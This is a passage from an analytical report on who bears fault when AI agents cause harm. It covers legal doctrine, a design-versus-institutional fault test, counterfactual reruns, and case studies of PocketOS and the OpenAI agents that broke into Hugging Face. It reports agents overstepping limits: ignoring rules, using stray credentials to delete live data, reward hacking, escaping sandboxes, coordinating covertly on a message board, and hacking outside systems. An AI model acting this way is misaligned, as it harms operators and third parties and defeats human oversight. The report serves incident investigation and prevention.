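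Disciplining an AI agent would not achieve much either. An official may behave better for fear of losing a job or savings, but an agent has neither. A manager can switch an agent off and a developer can retrain its model, but these are repairs to a product, and a company pays for them. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual means of controlling human agents, will work well on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

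### Legal personhood and dedicated assets

AI agents lack assets and legal standing under current law, but legislatures could change that. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the position in the United States, where an AI system is property. A victim cannot sue it, just as someone injured by an animal cannot sue the animal and sues the owner instead. A federal appeals court has held that only a natural person can be an inventor under patent law, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule out personhood for AI.

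The law has given legal standing to other nonhuman things. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. One of their models is maritime law. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. The agent would not have to be conscious, just as a ship does not.

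Mukherjee and Chang mention an older precedent, the Roman slave, who had no legal standing but could do business with a fund called the *peculium*. A creditor could claim the full amount from the master if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the fund's value if the slave had simply been managing the fund.

Requiring an AI agent to compensate victims from its own fund would suit an agent without an owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, its capital may be the only source of compensation. When an organisation runs the agent, the victim can already seek compensation from the organisation. The organisation would also have to supply the agent's fund, so it would bear the loss if a court seized the money.

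A fund could leave victims worse off if it capped their claims, as the *peculium* could. A retailer could then give its refund agent €1,000 and a separate legal identity, and so limit its total liability to a thousand customers to €1,000. The fund would help customers only if they could still sue the retailer for the rest, and it would then work much like compulsory insurance.

Giving the agent money would not make it blameworthy either, because money does not affect whether someone could have foreseen the harm or acted otherwise. An official with no savings can commit a personal fault, and an employer can be vicariously liable without being to blame. Testard rejects personhood for machines because he rejects the idea that they are autonomous, which was the reason for proposing personhood. Leibo and colleagues would reply that personhood only needs to be useful. By that standard, the case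 for it is weak wherever a victim can identify and sue the deployer.

### Laws that require intent

If the agent cannot be at fault, its organisation may not be at fault either. Some laws require a human state of mind, and under those laws there may be nobody to hold responsible. The main example in 2026 has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal US federal law against hacking.

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face, they would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and according to Johnson nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey,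 a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the act as it stands. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, makes a similar point and thinks Congress may need to step in.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks companies are losing the excuse that they did not know an agent could hack somebody. The first company whose agent did so could say this, but after several such incidents no company can. This is a good argument for negligence but a less convincing one for intent, because a company may know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that one of its own is doing so.

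French service fault avoids this problem because it does not require a guilty mind. Feutry did not have to identify a guard who had been careless or had intended the fire that burned his wheat. By the same reasoning, someone harmed by an AI agent would need to show only that testing or supervision fell short. But service fault leads to compensation, so it would not fill a gap in criminal law.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was also mainly concerned with compensation. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes him as saying "if you break it, you pay for it". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he planned a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. Such a rule would go further than service fault if it made firms pay even when they had taken every reasonable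 precaution.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

Arguing that the machine acted independently has been a poor defence in compensation cases so far. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that passengers could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada employees later told Moffatt that this was not allowed.

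Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission" (reproduced in an email discussion among lawyers, Daly 2024). The airline may never have put its argument in those words, but it is hard to see what else it could have meant.

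Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an agent can act. If anything, this difference makes the defence weaker for agents, because an organisation has to give an agent access before it can do anything.

California has put the same principle into a statute, AB 316. It became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the new section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement by the bill's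 sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

The ban removes only one defence, and the plaintiff still has to prove the claim. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain (California Legislature, 2025). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can point to the comparative fault of others. In the kettle case, the retailer could not argue that the agent had drawn up the wrong list by itself, but it could argue that the developer was partly to blame or that nobody could have foreseen the mix-up. The unread reports from customer service would weaken the argument about foreseeability.

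The banned argument may differ little from the permitted ones. A company that cannot argue that the AI acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have known what the AI would do, using much the same facts. But the second argument is riskier for the company because it invites questions about the company's tests, earlier incidents and the warnings it received.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wants to reach a similar result under existing law. In a speech on 25 September 2026, reported in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he objected to language that treats agents as people and so shields companies from liability. When a tool does what someone tells it to do, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He added that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Brinsa, he was referring to cases in which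 companies claimed that a system had escaped human control, but the records showed that it had done what it was told. A few days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026).

Ferguson's remarks as chairman are not law, and he does not think developers are liable for everything people do with their products. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider is liable for a customer's misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025.

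Ferguson's comparison with a tool also does not fit every case, since the PocketOS agent did something its rules prohibited. Brinsa answers that instructions and access are separate layers of authority. The agent broke its instructions, but it used only the access available to it, through a token that people had left within its reach. The company is therefore still a natural place to look for fault.

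### Operational agency

Even when a defendant can no longer blame the AI system, the plaintiff must still show what people intended, foresaw or neglected. Mukherjee and Chang propose using the system's behaviour as evidence of this. They call the method operational agency and describe it as a legal fiction that lets a court "see through" the system to the human choices behind it, without giving the system rights or duties.

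A court would examine how the system pursues an objective (goal-directedness) in place of intent, how it anticipates outcomes (predictive processing) in place of foresight, and its safety architecture in place of the standard of care. It would then put these findings in a causal graph that links the AI systems to the developers, the companies that adapted the model, the deployers and the users, and use the graph to divide responsibility among them.

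Mukherjee and Chang illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. To gather material, the agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted text. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool, so neither is easy to sue under existing doctrines. A court applying operational agency would examine how the system came to pursue its goal by copying, whether it had processed signs that the material was protected, and what limits its makers had placed on the agents it could create.

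Of the three traits, safety architecture is the most direct evidence of human fault, because people decide whether to build a spending limit or an approval step. The other two require an inference from a machine's processing to a person's mind. If the refund agent's records showed that it had registered two kettles with the same name, this would be evidence that the ambiguity was detectable and that a test or a look at the records might have revealed it. That would help prove negligence, but it would be weak evidence of intent, because it would not prove that the engineer had thought of the problem. Developers do not choose every goal-directed behaviour that emerges from training, so a court that mistook an agent's apparent purpose for its maker's purpose could blame the wrong person.

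### What an agent's error can still mean

People can say that an agent made an error without blaming it. "Error" then describes a difference between what the agent did and some standard, and helps investigators find the causes. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" in much this way, as a category for investigators.

The description is useful only if it names the standard. The refund agent paid the wrong thousand people because it followed an instruction to match orders by product name. That was an error by the standard of what the retailer wanted, but not by the standard of the instruction. An investigator should therefore examine the instruction, who wrote it and why nobody changed it. The PocketOS agent departed from its written rules, so its instructions cannot be the whole explanation. The investigator would want to know why the model disregarded those rules, and why a file the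 agent could access contained a token that could delete live data.

The description of an incident also needs to be specific enough for an investigator to check, which "the agent went rogue" is not. "The agent used a credential from an unrelated file to delete a volume, and no step required confirmation" identifies a file, a permission and a missing safeguard, and people were responsible for all three.

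## Telling a design fault from an institutional fault

An investigator may trace an agent's error to a file, a permission and a missing safeguard, each of which might be a design fault, a symptom of an institutional fault, or both. French law has no rule for telling the two kinds of fault apart. Accident researchers have a test for deciding when an individual deserves blame, but they designed it for people. The four-question test below draws on both French law and that test. It was devised for this report, so it has no legal force and no record of use.

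### Four questions

1. Can the investigator name one choice that, if it alone had been different, would have prevented the harm?
2. Would a sound process have caught that choice in time?
3. Does the error recur across deployments with different designs, or across organisations with the same design?
4. Had anyone warned the organisation?

The question about a single choice follows from defining a design fault as specific and identifiable. In the kettle case the answer is yes, because matching orders by product number would have sent the money to the right people. The choice must concern the agent's training, instructions, tools or permissions. Otherwise the employee's approval would count as a design fault, since refusing it would also have stopped the payments.

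A "no" can mislead too. If the bank details on file had also been scrambled, correcting the instruction alone would not have prevented the harm, but the instruction would still have been faulty. An investigator who finds no single decisive choice should try changing two at once before looking elsewhere.

The question about process comes from service fault, where judges take a public body's resources into account. A sound process is therefore one that a competent organisation of that size would run, even if it is far from perfect. The retailer could have paid ten refunds first and checked them by hand, which would have revealed the wrong kettle immediately. If it had run this trial before any two kettles shared a name, the trial would not have revealed the problem, and the later error could be a design fault without an institutional fault.

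Hindsight makes it hard to judge fairly whether a fault lay in the design or the institution. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* notes that hindsight skews judgement according to how severe the outcome was. Investigators can limit this effect by comparing the organisation's processes with those of similar organisations that had no accident.

Recurrence helps to show whether the trouble belongs to an organisation or travels with a design.

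| Where the error appears | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| In one organisation, in several agents with different designs | That organisation's processes |
| In several organisations that use the same design | The shared design |
| In several organisations with different designs | A weakness common to current agents, or a habit common to the industry |
| Once | Recurrence gives no answer |

If ten retailers bought the same refund agent and it refunded the wrong customers at all ten, the fault would probably be in the agent's design. If one retailer's refund, stock and delivery agents all confused similar products, even though different teams had built them, it would make more sense to examine how that retailer tests its agents.

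A warning limits what an organisation can claim it did not know. The French State was liable for infected transfusions from the time officials received the report on heating blood products. A design fault that nobody could have known about may not involve any failure of process. If somebody reports it and the organisation does nothing, there is an institutional fault as well.

Some warnings never get recorded because no harm followed. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off the requirement to approve each command their coding agents ran, because the interruptions slowed the work. Their computers also held credentials for live databases. Two of the agents then deleted tables from live systems. The developers had just created these scratch tables and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything, and the deletions did not meet the organisation's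 criteria for a security incident. But with the same access and no approval step, an agent could have destroyed real data on another task. An investigator who asks only for past incident reports would miss this risk.

Both faults can be present in one case, as with combined fault in French law. A decisive design choice is a design fault alone if no reasonable process would have caught it and nobody had reported it. If a reasonable process would have caught it, or if somebody had reported it and been ignored, there is also an institutional fault. If no choice stands out but the organisation deployed the agent without testing it, the fault is institutional.

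### Substituting another person

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the accident researcher James Reason (1997) begins his discussion of the test for people with a 1978 British judgment, in which Lord Denning said that in some jobs a single failure can justify dismissal. Reason objects that every pilot and control-room operator makes errors, so an employer who followed this rule would eventually have to sack them all.

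Reason prefers the substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone in the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. If the replacement would probably have done the same, given how events looked at the time, Johnston says that "apportioning blame has no material role to play" except to hide deficiencies in the system. Reason would also ask the person's colleagues whether they could be sure of not making a similar error.

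In Reason's scheme, an investigator applies the test only after checking whether the person intended the harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke workable safety rules. Reason thinks that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

Failing the test does not prove that the individual was at fault. Reason gives the example of a technician whose miswiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained colleague would have wired it differently. But the technician had largely taught himself, without adequate training or supervision, and the inquiry found that the underlying problems were in the system.

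NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which health managers use when an incident raises concerns about a member of staff, guards against this mistake. Managers start with the substitution test. If colleagues would have acted differently, managers must then ask whether the person had the same training as those colleagues, what experience they had, and whether their supervision met expected practice. If managers find a gap in training or supervision, they normally go back to examining the system, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

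### Rerunning the incident

Investigators can only imagine the substitution when a person made the error, but they can often carry it out when an AI agent did. Engineers restore the situation as it stood before the error, change one thing, let the agent continue and see what it does. They can replace the model, which is the closest match to replacing the employee, or keep the model and narrow its permissions, which is like keeping the same employee but taking away the key to the safe.

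*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who reads a completed transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The paper criticises AgentLocate, a method that defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome. AgentLocate has a model read the log and estimate what would have happened, without ever making the correction.

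A single rerun can also mislead, because a model may act differently each time in the same situation. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired 6.90% of them. If engineers narrow a permission, run the agent once and see no harm, the narrower permission may not be the reason. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by repeating a step many times and measuring how the spread of outcomes shifts, although its tests so far use synthetic cases in which the researchers already knew the right answer.

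A change can prevent the harm without correcting a fault. *ReplayRCA* says of its own scoring that an effective intervention may or may not coincide with a failure's earliest cause. The kettle refunds would have failed harmlessly if the retailer's bank account had been empty, but having money in the account was not a design fault. A rerun can identify the conditions the harm depended on, but the investigator still has to decide which of them fell short of a standard.

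Reruns also depend on records. Ezell and colleagues list what investigators may need, including the exact model version, its settings, the scaffolding code and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and its agreements with some customers meant it stored nothing by default. Investigators who start late may no longer be able to reconstruct the run.

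Even a perfect reconstruction covers only the agent and its surroundings. Investigators can't rerun the retailer's spring to see what would have happened if someone had been reading the mailbox. Reruns are therefore good evidence about design faults but weak evidence about institutional faults, which investigators have to establish from documents and interviews.

### Why shares of fault do not add up

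Suppose an agent that tidies a company's storage has deleted live customer records. It was running on an old model and had wide permissions, which let it delete anything in storage. Engineers copy the system and run the same task 100 times in each of four set-ups. With narrow permissions, the agent can delete only files it created itself. The invented numbers show in how many runs the agent deleted customer records.

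| | Wide permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| New model | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The team responsible for the model might say that the old model accounts for 80% of the problem, because replacing it prevents 16 of the 20 harmful runs. The team responsible for access could reply that the permissions account for 100%, because narrowing them prevents all 20. Both calculations are correct, but the percentages add up to 180%.

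The total exceeds 100% because the two changes prevent many of the same harmful runs. The records are lost only if the model tries to delete them and its permissions allow it, so removing either condition prevents the loss. If the new model had caused no harm, each change alone would have prevented all 20 runs, and the shares would have added up to 200%.

The number of harmful runs each repair removes also depends on the order of the repairs. If the company replaces the model first, that removes 16 harmful runs, and narrowing the permissions removes the remaining 4. If it narrows the permissions first, that removes all 20, and replacing the model then removes no more.

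The Shapley value, which *Causal Agent Replay* uses for steps that interact, averages over the possible orders:

- Model: (16 + 0) / 2 = 8 harmful runs, or 40%
- Permissions: (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 harmful runs, or 60%

These shares add up to 100% only because the formula makes them. It gives every order the same weight and leaves out what anyone knew and how hard each repair would have been. If narrowing the permissions would have taken five minutes and a colleague had asked for it twice, few people would think 60% reflected how badly the company had neglected it. It is more informative to say that the harm depended on wide permissions and that the old model made it about five times as frequent.

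The counts are also estimates. By the usual statistical methods, 20 harmful runs in 100 fit a true rate between roughly 13% and 29%, and 4 in 100 fit a rate between roughly 2% and 10%, so the new model is very probably safer. On its own, a count of zero in 100 could also fit a true rate of about 3%. The zeros here are more trustworthy because the narrow permissions make the deletion technically impossible if they work as intended.

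In the company's case, the table shows that the wide permissions were a design fault, because updating the model without narrowing them would still lead to about 40 losses in every 1,000 runs of this task. The old model did worse than a comparable replacement but, as with the Clapham technician, that is a reason to ask who kept it in use. Perhaps nobody was responsible for reviewing which model the agent used, but that can't be determined from the table.

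### PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS took place on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor, which makes the coding agent, or Anthropic, which makes the model, when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* a few days later. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation. The details about the token and the backups are better supported, because Railway confirmed several of them.

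According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the token was created to add and remove web domains, and PocketOS did not know that it could also delete stored data. Railway kept its customers' regular backups in the same volume as their data, so PocketOS lost both. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

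The data was recoverable. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, which Crane did not mention in the post he wrote during the outage. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored everything within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) includes both men's accounts.

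Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything, and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging. PocketOS had a token that covered its whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

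The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Restricting a token to one environment doesn't limit what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live website's domains, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live data. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions for only one option, a login system for outside apps.

**A single choice.** Changing any one of several choices could have prevented the deletion or made it reversible, and different companies made those choices. If PocketOS had kept the token out of the agent's reach, this deletion could not have happened, though the agent might have searched for another credential. A token that worked only for domains would also have prevented it. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent used an older route through Railway's programming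 interface, which deleted data at once. The same delay on that route would have let Crane reverse the deletion in moments.

An agent can supply a confirmation itself, which makes a confirmation step a weaker candidate. Crane recognises this and asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message.

The agent's conduct also contributed to the deletion, because a model that had stopped to ask about the credential would have deleted nothing. But nobody has identified the choice in its training or instructions that made it carry on, so under the definition used here, its conduct is only evidence of a possible design fault. Investigators could learn more by giving various models the same staging task, with a copy of the token in the same unrelated file and a dummy volume to delete. Neither Crane nor Railway describes such a test.

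Railway delayed an operation on its website but ran the same operation immediately through its programming interface. A sound process would have revealed this gap through a routine comparison of the two. According to Leib, Cooper said that improvements were already in development before the deletion. This suggests that Railway knew about some of the weaknesses, though Cooper did not say which.

PocketOS also had no recent independent copy of its data. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane points out. Reading that page carefully or practising a restoration would have revealed the problem. The missing copy did not cause the deletion, but it made the outage much worse and is therefore a contributing factor. A court might expect less of a small business like PocketOS than of a bank. Still, PocketOS's customers could not work without the data, so checking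 the backups was a modest thing to expect.

Railway's response is a separate matter. Crane says he contacted Cooper and Railway's head of solutions on X within ten minutes, and he quotes a reply from Cooper. More than 30 hours later, the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, though Cooper says the restoration itself took only half an hour. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. That is a design fault with an obvious fix, and it may account for some of the delay. But Railway had off-site copies all along. Much of the disruption to that Saturday's rentals came from the wait, which no change to the agent would have shortened.

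**Recurrence.** Agents from other companies have done similar things. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. A year later, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

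Experiments agree with the news reports. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) covers about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks with four agent products and six models. Agents took unauthorised actions across both products and models, and in one task, three of the four products destroyed an old settings file. *SNARE* (2026) tested 20 combinations of agent software and model, 500 times each, and 19.51% of the runs included unauthorised actions. The tasks were designed to tempt agents into overstepping, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

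The error therefore recurs across organisations with different designs. It is not peculiar to Cursor or Claude Opus 4.6, so switching to another agent would not have been a reliable fix. Because the error recurs, every deployer also has less excuse for leaving powerful credentials where an agent can find them.

If users asked Railway for narrower tokens for years, as Crane says, Railway had been warned about the weakness, though perhaps not about this particular danger. Crane also says that in December 2025, after an agent ignored an instruction to run nothing, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent. Neither account includes a direct warning to PocketOS. News about Replit's agent was a kind of public warning, but it carries less weight than a report from the company's own staff would.

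The best-supported finding is a design fault at Railway, in the route that deleted data immediately. Both sides describe it the same way, and Railway (2026) announced in its changelog of 1 May that users can now undo such deletions for 48 hours. There is also good evidence for two institutional faults, Railway's slow response and PocketOS's untested backups. The evidence is thinner for Railway's handling of requests about tokens, because the public has mainly Crane's account of it. What each company should pay depends on contracts as well as fault.

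### Whether every design fault is institutional

A critic could say that the contrast is false because a design fault is just an institutional fault described in more technical detail. Brinsa points out that people engineer an agent's autonomy. Someone selected the model, approved its instructions, connected its tools, issued its credentials and decided which actions needed consent. Those people worked for organisations, which either approved their choices or failed to check them. On this view, any bad design choice is also a failure in how the organisation makes or checks choices.

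An organisation cannot escape responsibility by showing that the fault lay in its own code. The distinction between a design fault and an institutional fault may make no difference to the victim's claim against the organisation, and French law would probably treat both as faults of the service.

But a bad choice does not always reveal a bad process. Careful organisations sometimes approve things that turn out badly, as the retailer might have done when no two kettles shared a name. Calling the process faulty because of the result is judging it by hindsight, and would make "institutional fault" mean only that something went wrong.

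More importantly, the two findings call for different repairs. Railway closed the immediate-deletion route within days. That protects customers from the next agent that tries to delete a volume, but it does not shorten the time a customer waits for help or ensure that the company notices the next mismatch between its website and its programming interface. A faster response would have restored Crane's data sooner, but a single command could still have deleted a customer's volume. An investigator who classes every fault as institutional risks recommending a new review committee while leaving the faulty code in place.

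Ezell and colleagues take a similar approach to their own categories. They accept that the line between an agent's system and its context can blur. Their example is a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour in training, which is part of the system but also encodes the task. They recommend using whichever category best helps identify a useful intervention, or using both.

Sorting faults by the repair they need doesn't always work, because one repair sometimes corrects both a design fault and an institutional fault. The team that ran its agents without approvals, discussed earlier, shows the difference. If one developer had switched approvals off against team rules, changing the setting and enforcing the rules would be separate repairs. But if a manager had decided that all agents would run without approvals to save time, the setting would be the organisation's policy,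 and reversing the policy would change the setting. The same is true of a company with one employee, who writes the agent's instructions and is the only person who could review them.

The search for causes also has no natural end. Somebody designed the review process that missed the faulty line, and somebody approved that design. In practice, investigators can stop at the last condition that an identifiable person or body can still change, but they will disagree about where that is. An organisation has an interest in stopping early, since correcting a line of code costs less than reorganising a department and looks better in public.

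## Both faults at once: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and run the agents, so it was both developer and deployer, whereas in the PocketOS case different companies had made the important choices. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's technical report, which includes a dated list of events, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers what the agents did and wrote. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

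### From the first notes to the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and submit a secret code to prove it succeeded. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. The agents could still fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's research network, and they discovered that they could leave notes for one another there.

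About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other notes in the package store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet | A team noticed an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
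| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store | Responders followed up an alert, linked it to the run and the notes, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic made the store unavailable | Responders found the administrator access and rebuilt the store; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
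| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the runs within six hours, and the next day they found the link to Hugging Face |

According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

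Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task without using the specified weakness, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about that system. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have passed with the code they already had.

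### The design evidence

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no control for setting one. The agent took over the machine it was running on, changed the time and also earned a reward. Engineers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

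OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating and this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as frequent but become more serious.

Each faulty training task was a specific choice that an engineer could have corrected, but no single task made the attack likely. OpenAI writes that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Its decision to train the research model for persistence and working with other agents fits the definition of a design fault better, because it was deliberate and the attack depended on both traits. The decision was not necessarily careless, since agents need persistence for long and difficult work, and other developers want it too.

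The rising trend is better evidence of an institutional fault. OpenAI measured it after the incident by reviewing the agents' written reasoning, and it could have tried the same during training. Hindsight helped, because OpenAI knew by then what to search for. Still, it had studied reward hacking for about a decade and knew that some cases slipped through.

The ExploitGym tasks are a clearer design fault. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Time spent working was probably a reason, along with difficulty. Agents with solvable tasks could finish and leave, while the others kept working, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. In some runs it allowed far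 more reasoning than its products do.

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. If that is right, models must have produced the code for some impossible tasks by other routes. If the estimate was also public before the July runs, OpenAI had a warning that many agents would have to either fail or cheat. OpenAI could have let an agent report that its task looked impossible and end the run without a penalty, but its report describes no such option.

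Many workloads also shared a credential for the package store. This is the easiest of the design choices to identify, and OpenAI corrected it on 5 and 6 July by removing the credential from new workloads. The credential had helped the agents in May and June, but they were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face without it.

OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test. Some had to be off, because OpenAI's products block dangerous hacking requests and would have blocked ExploitGym itself. Switching off others is harder to excuse. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, gives agents standing instructions to stay within bounds and offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, Codex's instructions and scaffolding cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of their earlier rate.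 The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. A developer might leave out the instructions because they could hide what a model is able to do, but that reason doesn't apply to a reviewer that only alerts people.

### What staff knew and did

The evidence of institutional fault begins in late May, when a team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with this information. OpenAI kept training the research model, and agents in training could still use the notes and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication, and that this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

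An institutional fault may therefore have helped to create a design fault. It is unknown how much the delay in May contributed, because the model would have learned some of the same habits from other training tasks. In the French case of *Laruelle*, by contrast, the individual fault caused the institutional one, because the soldier's deceit caused the army's failure to control its cars.

The decision of 27 June is more striking because the responders knew much of what was happening. They had linked the alert to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue, perhaps because an alert about hacking can look like a sign that a hacking test is working.

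Although this decision was specific and dated, it was not a design fault, because it did not concern the agent's training, instructions, tools or permissions. Whether it shows an institutional fault depends on what guidance the on-call staff had. OpenAI has since promised rules on which agent behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. That suggests staff had no specific rule to follow in June.

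A week later, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They took it offline, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that time about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen agents using one in May. This information had not reached those leaders when the tests resumed on 7 July.

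It would be hard to blame one person for this. A French court could hold a public body liable for such a chain of errors without deciding whether the team in May, the on-call staff or the leaders were at fault. The Conseil d'État did much the same when it held a hospital liable for a series of mistakes by several employees.

Detection was also slow. Agents had internet access for eleven days before the alert of 19 July. By then the attack was over, though OpenAI had done nothing deliberate to end it. A large group of agents had stopped running at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face had shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs on 19 July, less than six hours after the alert, so they could act quickly once they saw the danger.

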